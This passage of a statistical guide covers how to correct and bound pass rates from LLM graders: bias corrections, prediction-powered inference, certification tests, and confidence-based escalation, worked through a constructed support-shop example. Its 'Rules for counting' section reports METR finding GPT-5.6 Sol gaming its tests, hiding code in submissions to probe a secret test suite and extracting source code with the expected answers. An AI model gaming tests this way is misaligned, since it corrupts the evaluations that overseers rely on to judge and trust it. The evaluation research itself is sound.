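This grader's raw pass rate overstates the share of good replies when that share is below about 86% and understates it above that point. The raw rate also moves less than quality does, because *J* multiplies every change. If the share of good replies falls from 80% to 60%, the raw rate drops by only 13 points, to 69%. The shop's minimum raw rate of 80% corresponds to 76.9% good replies, so the share of good replies can fall about three points below what the head of support intended before the assistant misses the minimum.

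Grading more replies doesn't correct the raw rate. With 10,000 verdicts, the usual margin of error is 0.8 points, so the range around the raw rate is 81.2% to 82.8%, which excludes the true 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) simulated a similar grader with 1,000 verdicts at a time. The nominal 95% intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of θ where the grader's two kinds of error nearly cancelled.

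High agreement with people does little to ensure an accurate pass rate either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that the raw pass rate from a grader with an agreement rate of *r* can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − *r*. With the shop's 90% agreement, the raw rate would be 90% if the grader's only errors were passing bad replies, and 70% if its only errors were failing good ones.

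### Correcting for the grader's errors

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The shop's raw rate of 82% becomes (0.82 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 80%, and a raw rate of 69% becomes 60%. The method needs a grader with a *J* above zero. As *J* approaches zero, the correction divides by a very small number, which magnifies slight errors in the other figures.

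The shop only has estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so the corrected rate inherits their uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²

Here *n* is the number of machine verdicts, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good replies. With 10,000 verdicts, 40 bad replies and 160 good ones, the three terms in the brackets are 0.000015, 0.000210 and 0.000190. Dividing their sum by 0.65² gives a variance of 0.00098, or a 95% margin of 6.1 points. The verdicts contribute less than 4% of that variance, so even an infinite number of them would only narrow the margin to 6.0 points.

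For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval, which adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to each estimated error rate and slightly shifts the centre. It gives the shop 79.8%, plus or minus 6.3 points. They tested this interval on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, and it contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials for each of six models.

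The shop would get a better estimate by ignoring the grader. Of the 200 labelled replies, 160 were good, which gives a direct estimate of 80% with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200), or 5.5 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction discards this direct estimate, uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, and then divides the remaining uncertainty by *J*.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats labels alone. With many labels and unlimited verdicts, it has the smaller variance if

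θ(1 − θ) ≥ [ (1 − θ)*q*₀(1 − *q*₀) + θ*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) ] / *J*²

The shop's numbers are 0.16 on the left and 0.19 on the right, so it doesn't meet the condition. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.854 even in the most favourable case, when half the outputs are good. None of the seven graders that the researchers tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini did meet it. A team therefore can't assume that a well-regarded model will meet the condition.

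They also suggest choosing the mix of good and bad labelled outputs to narrow the interval. Under their rule, the shop would label about 70 bad replies and 130 good ones instead of 40 and 160, which cuts the margin from 6.1 points to 5.8. But the shop has to label a reply to learn that it is bad, so finding 70 at random would take about 350 labels. The rule is more useful to a team that already has a stock of known failures, provided they are typical of the failures the grader will have to grade.

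### Combining labels and verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) keeps the direct estimate from the human labels and uses the machine verdicts to adjust it. The estimate is

share of labelled replies that are good + λ × (pass rate on all replies − pass rate on labelled replies)

In the example, the grader passes 82% of both groups, so the adjustment is zero and the estimate stays at 80%. If it had passed 85% of the labelled replies instead, the sample would probably contain too many good replies by chance, and the method would lower the estimate by an amount that depends on the weight λ.

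The original form of PPI sets λ to 1, which trusts the grader fully. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this plain PPI is less precise than labels alone when the variance of the verdicts is more than twice their covariance with the labels. The shop's grader stays below that threshold, but one with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.50 would exceed it, and plain PPI would then widen the shop's margin from 5.5 points to 7.1.

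Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic addressed this in *PPI++* (2023) by choosing λ from the data. If a grader's verdicts are unrelated to quality, they get a weight of zero and the estimate uses only the labels, so in large samples the method never does worse than using the labels alone. For the shop, the best λ is the covariance between verdicts and labels divided by 1.02 times the variance of the verdicts, which is 0.104 / (1.02 × 0.1476), or about 0.69.

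| What the shop reports | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate, with the grader's errors ignored | 82% | 0.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 80% | 6.1 |
| 200 human labels alone | 80% | 5.5 |
| Plain PPI | 80% | 4.4 |
| PPI++ | 80% | 4.1 |

The shop would need about 360 human labels to get a margin of 4.1 points from labels alone, so the 10,000 machine verdicts replace about 160 human labels.

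Splitting the replies by verdict shows why they add so little. According to the labels, 92.7% of the replies that the grader passed are good, and so are 22.2% of those it failed. The overall rate is therefore

0.82 × 92.7% + 0.18 × 22.2% = 80%

The 10,000 verdicts determine the 0.82 and the 0.18 almost exactly. The two percentages come only from people reading 164 passed replies and 36 failed ones, so even a million more verdicts would not make them more exact. Those samples leave margins of 4.0 and 13.6 points. Weighted and combined, they give a margin of 4.1 points, which is all the uncertainty that PPI++ leaves.

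Using the grader to estimate a pass rate saves the shop about 160 minutes of labelling if one person labels every reply, or twice that if two people do. That saving is useful because the shop already pays for the verdicts to find bad replies, but it would be a poor reason to build a grader from scratch.

### How many labels a grader can save

The ceiling doesn't come from PPI++ being a weak method. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator can beat it if all it sees is a set of outputs with both human and machine verdicts and a further set with machine verdicts only, each verdict being a plain yes or no. (An unbiased estimator is one that is right on average over repeated samples.) However many machine verdicts a team collects, they can multiply the value of its labels by at most

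1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human and machine verdicts. For the shop, ρ² is 0.46 and the ceiling is 1.85. Its 200 labels can never be worth more than about 370, and with 10,000 verdicts they are nearly there.

The stricter grader from the comparison of agreement measures (sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.90) has a ceiling of 1.75. It is better at catching bad replies but slightly less useful for estimating the pass rate. A team that wants one grader for both jobs may have to decide which job matters more.

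The paper's best-known result concerns graders that are no better than the model they judge. If the agreement rate between human and machine verdicts is at least 50% and no higher than the evaluated model's true score, then ρ² is at most 0.5, and the machine verdicts can at most double the value of the labels.

The shop doesn't meet the second condition, because its grader agrees with people on 90% of replies and only 80% of the replies are good. So the theorem doesn't apply, and a factor above two would have been possible. The shop's factor is still below two because of its own correlation.

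The condition that agreement is no higher than the model's score holds exactly when at least half of the outputs the grader fails are good. The shop's grader correctly fails 1,400 replies and wrongly fails 400, so a fail is fairly informative. If 95% of replies were good and the grader's error rates stayed the same, it would fail 475 good replies a day and only 350 bad ones. Its agreement of almost 94% would be below the assistant's score, so the theorem would apply. The actual ceiling would be 1.36, lower than the theorem's, and 200 labels would be worth at most about 270.

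The grader thus helps least when the assistant being measured is very good. In experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues saw savings above a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

Two approaches fall outside the proof's assumptions. A grader could report how confident it is, which carries more information than a yes or no, although the researchers find a slightly weaker limit there too. A team could also accept an estimator that is wrong on average if it varies less from sample to sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its method looks for the combination of failure rate and grader error rates that makes the observed verdicts most likely, considering only error rates inside a range estimated from the labels.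 For the shop's specificity, that range would be roughly 0.61 to 0.77.

Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that also groups outputs by the grader's confidence had an error up to about 30% lower than the strongest competitor's. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. These are best-case figures, so a team with a few hundred labels will probably see a smaller reduction.

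### One set of labels for two assistants

Suppose the shop tries out a new assistant. To save time, the staff don't label any of its replies. Instead, they correct both assistants' pass rates with the sensitivity and specificity they measured on the old one. 84% of the new assistant's replies are actually good, and its bad replies are more blatant, so the grader catches 95% of them instead of 70%.

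| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are good | 80% | 84% |
| Specificity of the grader | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Raw pass rate | 82% | 80.6% |
| Corrected with the old assistant's labels | 80% | 77.8% |
| Corrected with its own labels | 80% | 84% |

The new assistant is four points better, but its raw pass rate is lower because fewer of its bad replies pass. Correcting with shared labels makes the mistake larger. It subtracts the same number from both raw rates and divides both by the same *J*, which multiplies the gap between them by 1/*J* and keeps its direction. A shared correction can therefore never repair a wrong order in the raw verdicts, and the wider gap makes that order look more decisive.

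*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded the answers. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, followed by the grader's *J* on each model's answers.

| | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
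|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | −0.8 | +14.9 | +13.7 |
| *J* on Gemma 3's answers | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| *J* on Qwen's answers | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

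In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 points, but the raw verdicts put it well behind. When Mistral Large was the grader, the shared correction put it 33 points behind (95% interval −49 to −19). Because the interval excluded zero, a reader would have had good reason to believe this wrong result.

Using separate labels removed the false confidence from the Rogan–Gladen estimate but didn't make it useful. Its interval with Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53, because a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers makes the correction almost worthless. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size by about nine or ten points, and doubling the labels barely changed its estimates. Three of its four intervals for biology, across both label budgets, lay entirely above the true gap.

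Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. *J* should be high enough on each model's outputs for the correction to be stable, and the difference between the two values, Δ*J*, should be close to zero, with an interval that includes zero. In biology, the Δ*J* intervals ran from −0.46 to −0.13 and from −0.51 to −0.19, and both exclude zero, which is clear evidence against sharing labels.

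Fiedler calls a Δ*J* interval that includes zero necessary but not sufficient. In maths, both intervals included zero, yet the shared correction still turned a near-tie into a confident lead for Qwen. When the true gap between two models is tiny, even a small difference in how the grader treats them can outweigh it.

The checks also require much of the labelling that shared labels were meant to avoid, since the staff must label some of the new assistant's replies to measure *J* on them. With 200 labels for each assistant, the shop's margin on Δ*J* would be about 0.17. It would probably notice the 0.25 difference in the example, but it could easily miss a difference of 0.10. If the staff have already labelled 200 of the new assistant's replies, they may as well use those labels for a separate PPI++ estimate.

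This is a single case study of older, fairly small models, and Fiedler doesn't present biology as typical. Still, raw verdicts gave the wrong answer in all four comparisons. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme version of the same problem. If a grader marks answers by comparing them with its own, and every model under test is right wherever the grader is right, the grader will rank the models in reverse order, because the best model disagrees with it most often, and only where the grader is wrong.

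### When the labelled replies are out of date

The shop labelled 200 replies from one day but wants a pass rate every day. Researchers disagree about which correction to use when the labelled outputs differ from the machine-graded ones.

Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen, which assumes only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same and allows the share of good outputs to change. PPI assumes that the average gap between machine and human verdicts stays the same, but that gap usually changes when the share of good outputs does. In their simulations, half of the graded outputs were good. As the share of good outputs in the labelled set varied from 25% to 75%, Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased, while PPI became biased.

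*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead favors PPI over Rogan–Gladen. It proves that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance, and that another efficient method it derives is equivalent to PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts. But it relates its analysis to the simplest kind of missing data, where chance alone decides which outputs have a human label. That condition holds when the labels come from a random sample of the same day's replies, but not when they come from last month.

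So the two results don't contradict each other. It is harder to know whether the grader's error rates stay fixed when quality changes. The table shows the shop's existing 200 labels applied to two possible later days. On one, the assistant makes the same kinds of mistake more often. On the other, it makes mistakes as often as before, but they are harder to spot, and the grader's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.40.

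| | Day of the labels | More mistakes of the same kinds | Mistakes harder to spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that are good | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Raw pass rate | 82% | 69% | 88% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 80% | 60% | 89% |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.69 | 80% | 71% | 84% |

Rogan–Gladen is exactly right on one day and worse than the raw rate on the other. PPI++ is wrong on both days, but by less than 12 points each time. Fiedler shows that the formulas differ only in the weight they give the verdicts, so setting λ to 1/*J* turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen. For the shop, that weight would be 1.54 instead of 0.69. With the larger weight, the estimate moves by the full amount of a real change in quality, but the same weight applies equally to shifts in the verdicts caused by changes in the grader's errors.

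The shop can't tell from the verdicts alone whether a rise from 82% to 88% means that the assistant has improved or that its mistakes have become subtler. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the length or style of outputs could break their assumption. They suggest measuring error rates separately for, say, short and long outputs, though this leaves fewer labels for each group.

PPI++ is the better choice on days when staff have labelled a random sample. Between those days, Rogan–Gladen is better if the assistant, the customers' questions and the grader are all unchanged, though its interval shows only the minimum uncertainty. If any of the three has changed, new labels are the only reliable remedy.

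### Certifying that quality is high enough

Sometimes a team has to decide whether a system meets a threshold, for example to show a client that at least 75% of replies are good. An estimate of 80% with a wide margin of error doesn't settle that. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, January 2026) presents a statistical test for this. The test assumes the system is not good enough and certifies it only if there is strong evidence against that assumption. The team sets the risk it will accept of certifying a system that should have failed, typically 5%.

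The test uses failure rates. The highest acceptable rate of bad replies is α, here 25%. A few steps convert α into a cut-off for the machine verdicts.

1. Work out what share of replies the grader would fail if exactly 25% were bad. By the same reasoning as for the raw pass rate, this is α′ = (1 − *q*₁) + *J*α = 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.25, or 21.25%.
2. Subtract a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors, which corresponds to a 5% risk. The standard error covers the verdicts and both estimated error rates:

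   √[ α′(1 − α′)/*n* + α²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + (1 − α)²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] ≈ 0.0226

3. Certify the assistant if the grader fails a smaller share than the result, 21.25% − 3.7% = 17.5%.

The shop's grader fails 18% of replies, so the test doesn't certify the assistant at 75%. It would at 74%, where the cut-off rises to 18.1%. If the shop knew the grader's error rates exactly, the safety margin would shrink to 0.7 points and the assistant would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap", and it arises here because the shop has only 200 labels.

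The grader may not help here either. The researchers derive a condition for when their test is more likely than human labels alone to certify a system that deserves it. To meet that condition, the shop would need a *J*² above 0.62, but it has 0.42. Its 200 human labels alone put the assistant almost exactly on the borderline for certification at 75%. A test based on PPI++ would certify the assistant, since the lower limit of the PPI++ estimate is about 76.5%.

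Feng and colleagues found much the same in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, where tests based on PPI usually detected good systems more often than theirs did. They defend their test by pointing out that it makes the grader's error rates explicit, which helps a team choose a grader and decide how many labels to collect. That is a fair reason to use it for planning, but the shop has little reason to prefer the less powerful test for the final decision.

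The risk can also exceed the promised 5%, by an amount that shrinks as the numbers of verdicts, bad labelled outputs and good labelled outputs grow. The paper's summary describes a guarantee for finite samples, but the theorem allows this excess. With only 40 bad replies, the shop should treat 5% as approximate. Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may fail when labels are very few or failures very rare, as is usually the case with the most serious faults.

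The guarantee also assumes that nobody used the labels to choose the grader, just as a fair test of a prompt needs labels that nobody used to tune it. If the shop has to use the same 200 labels to choose a grader and to certify the pass rate, the researchers advise a standard correction for multiple tests, such as dividing the accepted risk by the number of graders tried. With five graders, the accepted risk falls from 5% to 1%, and the shop's cut-off for certifying 75% falls from 17.5% to about 16%.

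## Setting cut-offs and choosing which outputs people read

A client might buy the shop's assistant because of a certificate that at least 75% of its replies are good, but the certificate doesn't help the customer with the headphones, who got a wrong reply. Whether to send a reply unread depends on the chance that this particular reply is bad, rather than on the average over many outputs, which is what matters for a release decision.

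In the constructed example, the grader's 82% pass rate is close to the true 80%, so the head of support can keep the assistant in service on roughly that evidence, after allowing for the margin of error. But 600 of the 8,200 passes (7.3%) are wrong, and a nearly accurate average does not protect the customers who receive those outputs.

An average can be right even when the individual verdicts are nearly useless. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five language models mark physics work that people had also marked. On 55 scripts of five essays each, showing the models example essays with their marks brought the average mark close to the human average, but the models' ranking of the scripts had almost no relation to the human ranking. In the paper's example, if five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18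 and 20, a marker who awards those marks in reverse order gets the average and the spread exactly right. The models did much better on structured questions (a rank correlation above 0.6) and on plots drawn with code (above 0.83), so a team has to check how well the model's ranking matches the human one on its own task.

### What people find by reading

Suppose an agent takes two minutes to read a reply and always judges it correctly. The table compares two ways for the shop to spend its agents' time.

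| | Random 5% of passes | All fails |
|---|---|---|
| Replies read | 410 | 1,800 |
| Time | 14 hours | 60 hours |
| Bad replies found | 30 | 1,400 |
| Good replies rescued | 0 | 400 |
| Bad replies left among the passes | 570 | 600 |

A person who reads the failed replies finds about 23 bad ones an hour, compared with two an hour when reading replies at random. Reading the failed replies also lets the shop send 400 good ones that it would otherwise have held back.

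Reading a random sample of the replies that passed shows how many are bad but removes few of them. Finding 30 bad replies among 410 gives an error rate of 7.3%, plus or minus 2.5 points, and a week of such reading narrows the margin to about one point. To catch half of the 600 bad replies, agents would have to read half of all the replies that passed, which would take 137 hours a day.

Targeted reading finds more errors than random reading if the shop knows where most of the errors are. Suppose 1,500 of the passes concern orders between day 31 and day 60, and these contain 400 of the 600 bad replies. Reading all 1,500 takes 50 hours and finds 400 errors, while 1,500 passes drawn at random would contain about 110. The shop can't use the error rate in this group as its overall rate, so it should also read a random 5% of the other 6,700 passes. If those 335 replies contain 10 errors, multiplying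 by 20 gives an estimate of 200 errors among the 6,700, and adding the 400 already found gives an estimated total of 600.

The random part is also how the shop would discover such a group. Agents reading these replies shouldn't know which ones passed, since people who have seen a verdict tend to shift their own judgement towards it.

### A cut-off from the costs of errors

Suppose the shop's grader returned a score, and raising the cut-off gave it the same sensitivity (0.85) and specificity (0.90) as the stricter grader described earlier. It would then fail 3,000 replies a day and pass 200 bad ones. Having a person read a reply costs $1, at $30 an hour. The head of support estimates that sending a bad reply costs $10 on average, including honouring some wrong promises and handling complaints. All these figures are invented.

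| Rule | Replies read | Bad replies sent | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything unread | 0 | 2,000 | $20,000 |
| Current cut-off | 1,800 | 600 | $7,800 |
| Stricter cut-off | 3,000 | 200 | $5,000 |
| Read everything | 10,000 | 0 | $10,000 |

The stricter cut-off is the cheapest, even though the grader makes more errors with it. Moving to it adds 1,200 readings and catches 400 more bad replies, at $3 per bad reply caught. Reading the remaining 7,000 replies would catch the last 200 bad ones at $35 each. The stricter cut-off is the best of the four whenever a missed bad reply costs between $3 and $35, so the head of support doesn't need an exact figure. She would need 100 hours of agents' time a day instead of 60.

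The same reasoning gives a rule for a single reply. If the chance that it is good is *p*, a bad reply costs *L* and a reading costs *r*, then sending it unread costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The shop should send it unread if that is less than *r*, which means

*p* > 1 − *r*/*L*

If *r* is $1 and *L* is $10, the cut-off is 0.90. It falls to 0.50 for a cheap cable, where a wrong promise might cost $2, and rises to 0.99 for a camera, where one might cost $100. Using one cut-off for all orders would waste agents' time on cables and let too many errors through on cameras. If agents catch only three-quarters of the bad replies they read, reading is worth less, and the cut-off for the average reply falls from 0.90 to about 0.87.

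In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) cite work from 1970 and 2001 on setting cut-offs from known costs. They didn't have such costs, so they set a tolerance of two points of lost accuracy and looked for the cheapest cut-off within it. A tolerance is easier to agree on than costs, but it counts all errors equally, whether they are about a cable or a camera. Neither method applies where the law requires a person to decide.

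### Escalation by the grader's confidence

The cost rule needs a probability for each reply, and a language model can supply a number that looks like a probability. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared three ways of getting this number. They used seven open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters to grade students' answers from three datasets. These were RiceChem (long answers about chemistry), SciEntsBank (short answers about science) and Beetle (short answers about electronics and circuits). In each case, the model decided whether an answer met one requirement.

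The researchers measured expected calibration error. They sorted verdicts into ten bands by confidence, took the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts. The error is zero when a grader's confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

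| Source of the confidence figure | Model calls | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rates its own confidence from 1 to 10 | 1 | 0.166 |
| Share of five runs that agree | 5 | 0.229 |
| Probability the model assigns to the word "yes" or "no" | 1 | 0.235 |

Asking the grader for its confidence was the best calibrated method and among the cheapest, but an average gap of 17 points is still large. With the two single-call methods, 86% of the confidence scores were above 0.8, while the graders were right on only about 70% to 78% of the answers. Sending people every verdict scored 0.8 or below would have given them fewer verdicts than the graders got wrong. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) also found that graders' confidence significantly overstates how often they are right.

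For escalation, the shop needs a grader that reports lower confidence on wrong verdicts than on right ones. This matters more than calibration. A grader that reports 0.75 for every verdict and is right 75% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence can't help anyone choose what to read. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for this purpose. The best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged only 0.668 when it rated its own confidence.

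Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues calculated what share of verdicts a school could accept automatically with a 5% error rate among those accepted. In their best runs, it was between 11.5% and 19.5%, so teachers would still have to review at least four verdicts in five. The shop's share might be higher, because the current leading models are much better than the ones tested and a refund policy is easier to check than a chemistry explanation, but the shop would have to measure it before counting on any saving.

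### A guarantee for the verdicts that are kept

A cut-off can meet its target by luck on the labelled outputs used to choose it, so it needs testing on other labelled outputs, as a grader's prompt does. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) chose a cut-off on one half of the data and measured the error on the other.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) accounts for chance when choosing the cut-off. The team using it sets α, the highest share of kept verdicts that may disagree with people, and δ, the accepted risk of exceeding that share. The method guarantees that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the grader agrees with people on at least 1 − α of the verdicts it keeps.

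1. People label a random sample of outputs from the same source as those the grader will judge.
2. Starting with the strictest confidence cut-off, the software counts how many kept verdicts disagree with the labels.
3. It calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, which is the highest rate that would produce so few disagreements with a probability of at least δ.
4. It lowers the cut-off step by step and stops when the limit rises above α. The last cut-off before that point is the one to use.

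The shop can apply this to its passes alone, since those are the replies it sends unread. Its labelled sample contains 164 passes, of which 12 are wrong. Suppose 100 of the passes have a confidence of at least 0.95, and one of those 100 is wrong. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, the upper limit on the error rate is 3.8%, so this cut-off qualifies. At a cut-off of 0.90, the shop would keep 130 passes, five of them wrong. The observed error rate of 3.8% is below α, but the upper limit is 7.0%, so 0.90 doesn't qualify.

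On a full day, a cut-off of 0.95 would let about 5,000 passes go out unread. Based on the sample, about 50 of them would be wrong, though the guarantee allows 250. Agents would read the other 3,200 passes and the 1,800 fails, which would take 167 hours. The guarantee therefore requires a lot of reading when a shop has few labels. It also applies only to the average over kept passes, so all 250 permitted errors could fall on customers who write between day 31 and day 60.

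Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts, with 500 labels, a target of 90% agreement and a δ of 10%. They repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Rule | Verdicts kept | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all of GPT-4's verdicts | 100% | 0% |
| Keep GPT-4's verdict if its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Keep as many GPT-4 verdicts as the labels seem to allow | 57.7% | 47.5% |
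| The guaranteed method | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The method kept almost as many verdicts as the rule that took the labels at face value, and met the target almost twice as often. It cost less than using GPT-4 for every verdict, because it tried two cheaper models first and used GPT-4 only when their confidence was low. The cheaper models produced over half of the kept verdicts.

Better confidence estimates also helped. The researchers showed the grader five examples of one human annotator's choices and asked for a verdict, then repeated this for each of four other annotators and averaged the probabilities. With GPT-4 as the grader, this cut the calibration error on the summaries from 0.196 to 0.039.

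The guarantee depends on the labelled outputs coming from the same source as the new ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this condition by using one set of chatbots for the labels and different chatbots for the test. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, but the share of verdicts it kept fell, from 63.2% to 55.4% at a target of 85%. This result is encouraging for a shop that changes its assistant, but the experiment didn't test a change of criterion or grader.

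The method also assumes that disagreement tends to rise as confidence falls. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), this assumption fails when a grader chooses among many alternatives, because its probability is spread thinly over them. The shop's grader avoids this problem because it chooses between only two verdicts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to checks of factual answers. It limits the error rate among accepted verdicts and uses a second cut-off to decide what happens to the uncertain ones.

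Cases the grader declines to judge go to people, who may also find them hard. Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each pair of chatbot answers. On average, 81.5% of people backed the majority choice on pairs the method had declined to judge, compared with 90.2% on pairs it had judged. Two agents might therefore decide such a case differently.

### What confident errors do

Escalation catches errors only where the grader is unsure. Li and colleagues tested graders on two sets of answer pairs, RewardBench and the harder JudgeBench, and measured how many of each grader's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more.

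| Grader | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

If 41% of the shop's 600 wrong passes were confident, 246 bad replies would still go out after people had read every uncertain pass. Jung and colleagues' method doesn't remove these errors either, but it keeps fewer verdicts when they are more common. If they are common even at the highest confidence, no cut-off qualifies and everything goes to people.

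Confident errors are more common in some kinds of material. Jev's error rate at high confidence was 7.9% when the worse of two answers was more elaborately written, and 1.5% when the better one was. The graders did worst when checking general answers for false claims without a reference text. Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on only 54% to 56% of these answers, with an average confidence between 0.91 and 0.96. Jev's confidence on these answers was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so no cut-off could have helped.

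Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model can work well. Li and colleagues fixed a confidence cut-off of 0.9 for Jev in advance and sent the pairs below it, 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs, to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. Sending GPT-6 the confident cases as well wouldn't have helped, because on 2,332 items where Jev's confidence was 1, the two models were both right or both wrong on all but two. Some of their shared errors are probably due to faulty labels. Rao and Callison-Burch's results for Jev are consistent with these findings.

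Cut-offs also transfer badly from one kind of output to another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model, Li and colleagues' rule chose a cut-off of 0.7 from 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench. On new pairs, this cut-off gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench, exceeding the two-point tolerance. Using a cautious lower limit instead of the observed accuracy cut the risk of exceeding the tolerance from about 45% to about 5% with around 100 labels. Choosing a separate cut-off for each kind of task brought that risk below 1%. The shop should check its cut-off separately for orders on either side of day 30.

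The remaining way to learn about confident errors is to read a random sample of the confident passes. If 50 of the 5,000 were wrong, a 5% sample would contain two or three of them. Catching those would protect few customers, but if the number of errors in the sample rose to 15, the shop would know that its cut-off had stopped working.

### Rules for counting

Some outputs don't fit either verdict, and people have to decide how to count them. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In some runs, the model exploited the test instead of solving the task. For example, in one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret test suite, and in another it extracted source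 code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

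The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs of the same model. The interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects uncertainty under one counting rule, and the other two estimates fall outside it. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do without cheating, counting it as success gives the model credit for breaking the test, and leaving it out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the figures robust, and relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

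The shop has a milder version of this problem. Under its rewritten criterion, a reply that only asks for a missing delivery date passes. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 10,000 replies do this, and the grader passes them all. Counting them as passes gives the same 82% as before. Leaving them out gives 7,200 of 9,000, or 80%, and counting them as fails gives 72%. If the minimum is 80%, the assistant stays in service under the first two rules and is withdrawn under the third. The head of support should choose the rule before she sees the day's figures, because choosing afterwards would mean knowingly deciding whether the assistant stays in service.

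She also has to decide whether to count replies before or after agents correct them. The assistant wrote 8,000 good replies, or 80%. If agents correct all 1,400 bad replies that the grader failed, customers receive 9,400 good ones, or 94%. The higher figure describes the whole service, including 60 hours of human work a day. A shop that used it to justify cutting those hours would lose the corrections that raised the figure from 80%.

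## Keeping the settings valid when models, outputs and criteria change

The shop in the constructed example set its cut-offs using error rates from 200 replies written on one day. Those rates describe one version of the grader applying one wording of the criterion to one assistant's replies. All three will eventually change, and the daily pass rate alone can't show which one did.

### When the grader model changes

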